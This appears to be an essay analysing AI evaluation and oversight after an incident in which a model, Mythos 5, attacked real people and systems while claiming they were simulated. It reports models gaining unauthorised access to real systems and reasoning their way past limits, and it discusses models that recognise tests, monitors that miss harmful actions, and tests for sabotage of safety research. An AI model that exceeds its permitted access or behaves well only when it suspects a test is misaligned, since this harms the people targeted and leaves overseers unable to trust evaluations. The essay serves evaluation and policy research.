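The July incident weakens the excuse that a model only misbehaved because it thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people. In the replays it gave reasons that didn't support this conclusion, which Järviniemi and colleagues sorted into 15 types. One was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. All of the invalid reasons pointed towards a simulation, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this pattern in the model's output a form of "motivated reasoning", but admit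 that its cause is difficult to analyse.

The same thing can happen outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that in 0.76 percent of internal work, which would be 7,600 cases in a million tasks, one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model has called its surroundings simulated.

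Good conduct is harder to interpret. Anthropic and the Institute agree that the models' measured conduct has improved, but they draw different conclusions from it. In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The Institute replies that it can't tell whether the models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests.

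Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If each run were an independent trial, a true rate of 1 percent or more would produce no attempts less than 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the rate is probably below 1 percent. This limit would be weaker if the model had recognised the test in many of the runs. If it had done so in 80 percent of them, to use an invented figure, and always behaved well in those, only the other 60 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those 60 runs would be compatible with a rate of almost 5 percent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The result would still rule out conduct like that of Mythos 5, but not a rate that would be alarming in an agent that carries out thousands of tasks.

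### Other ways to watch

The Institute found the same limit in tests unrelated to hacking. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in the role of a research assistant at a frontier AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. When the Institute tested two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage on its own initiative, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models did. But all the models tested could reliably tell the Institute's scenarios from records of real use when asked.

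A model may be able to recognise a test without acting differently because of it. In the cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45 percent of cases when the researchers asked about the purpose, but it had almost never mentioned this while working. It also behaved worse than any other model tested. A test can therefore still reveal a good deal about a model that would recognise it if asked.

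Huang and colleagues tried to predict loss of control from many small tests instead of one large scenario. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores, because they assumed that control is at risk only if all three conditions are present.

They compared the scores with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases and found a correlation of 0.84, which fell to 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios. Squared, these figures mean that the scores account for about 71 and 32 percent of the variation. The method is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what one will do in a particular situation. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's weak points lowered its failure rate without making it much less useful. But both the scores and the failures came from tests, so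 a model that behaved well only in tests would look safe on both measures.

Developers can also monitor what models do in real use. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanations can miss a harmful action, because invalid reasoning can make the action look acceptable. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor, which reviewed records afterwards, would probably have missed the problem for this reason. In the Institute's case, however, Anthropic says the safeguards it uses for its released model Fable 5 would have flagged the conduct immediately if they had been on.

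Tests sometimes miss behaviour that appears in real use. Before widening internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concludes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would rely more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident plans, and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use.

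The British government's own experts are also cautious. On 29 November 2026, the day before Burnham appealed for lasting human control, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to him. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described current safety methods as having "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' summary of the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), there is also no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems. They may still work, but without that proof, a regulator who reads a good test result today can't assume the same test will be enough for the next model.

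The evidence therefore favours the critics' view that a clean test result is weak evidence about a model that recognises tests. This is a practical problem, because the Institute could not explain the improvement. There is much less support for the critics' broader claim that watching a model reveals little. Tests, transcripts and network monitoring exposed the conduct of Mythos 5, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not have analysed the incident without the model's written reasoning.

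A better test would separate alignment from a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Researchers could build scenarios from records of real work, check that a newer model doesn't suspect a test, and measure its behaviour again. If Opus 5.5 still made no attempt in several hundred such runs, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. If its rate rose towards that of Mythos 5, much of the improvement since July would have come from the model noticing the tests.

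### Rules for users and rules for developers

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on lending and hiring, the system's design did more to prevent discrimination than the people overseeing it did, even though human oversight has its strongest legal basis in those two areas.

In the July incident the Institute was in a user's position, since it was running another organisation's model, and a user can do a lot to contain an agent. It has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls, and has improved its isolation and monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". A rule requiring users to meet this standard would have been useful in July whatever the model's inclinations were.

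Isolation is less useful to the engineer, because the agent has to reach the firm's servers. The maintainer was in an even weaker position, with no contract with the Institute or Anthropic and no say in how either supervised the model. Rules on users protect people like the maintainer only if the user is careful.

Rules for users also can't remove the cause if it lies in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured models that draw whatever conclusion lets them continue. Mythos 5 might then treat its targets as simulated because it could finish the task only if they were. This would explain why its invalid reasons all supported the same conclusion. But the researchers call their evidence indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. The supermarket chain's recruiter would be even less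 able to find out how a model was trained.

| Finding | What it implies for users | What it implies for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice | Set rules for when to overrule the system | Remove the bias before the sale |
| An explicit order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays | State clear limits, and enforce them outside the agent | Train and test models to respect limits |
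| Warnings had little effect once an attack had begun | Review risky plans at the start | Build safeguards that interrupt an action |
| Newer models recognise tests more often | Report what agents do in real use | Let outsiders study the training, not only the finished model |

Developers can search records that users cannot, which is another reason to put duties on developers. After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else of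 similar severity. This larger search is good evidence that severe cases were rare, but outsiders have to trust a search that the developer designed and its own model carried out.

Outside access currently depends a good deal on the developer's consent. Anthropic and the Institute agreed that a few researchers from each could read the full transcripts of the July incident, and the Institute is sharing them with METR for an independent review. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the Institute, which it had never done with a model before, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The Institute examined the model only after its release, as part of its October study.

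Defenders of the older rules can accept most of this. Green proposed moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Developers could face the same requirement before training or releasing a model, and the EU's code of practice and the companies' own thresholds already contain parts of it. The older tradition can therefore cover developers by requiring proof and disclosure rather than by relying on a person in the loop.

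On this third disagreement, the evidence strongly supports the view that rules that apply only to users aren't enough, because users can contain an agent but can't change or even inspect how a developer trained it. The case for placing duties on developers is less clear. Nobody has shown that training caused Mythos 5's behavior, and the Institute's letter suggests that a developer who wanted to prove a much stronger model safe might not know how.

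To help answer the question about training, a developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in how strongly they are rewarded for finishing a task, then let outside researchers replay the July incident with both. If the version with the weaker reward attacked far less often, regulators would have a good reason to make rules about training itself. If the two versions behaved alike, regulators would do better to concentrate on containment and on finding out what else caused the conduct.
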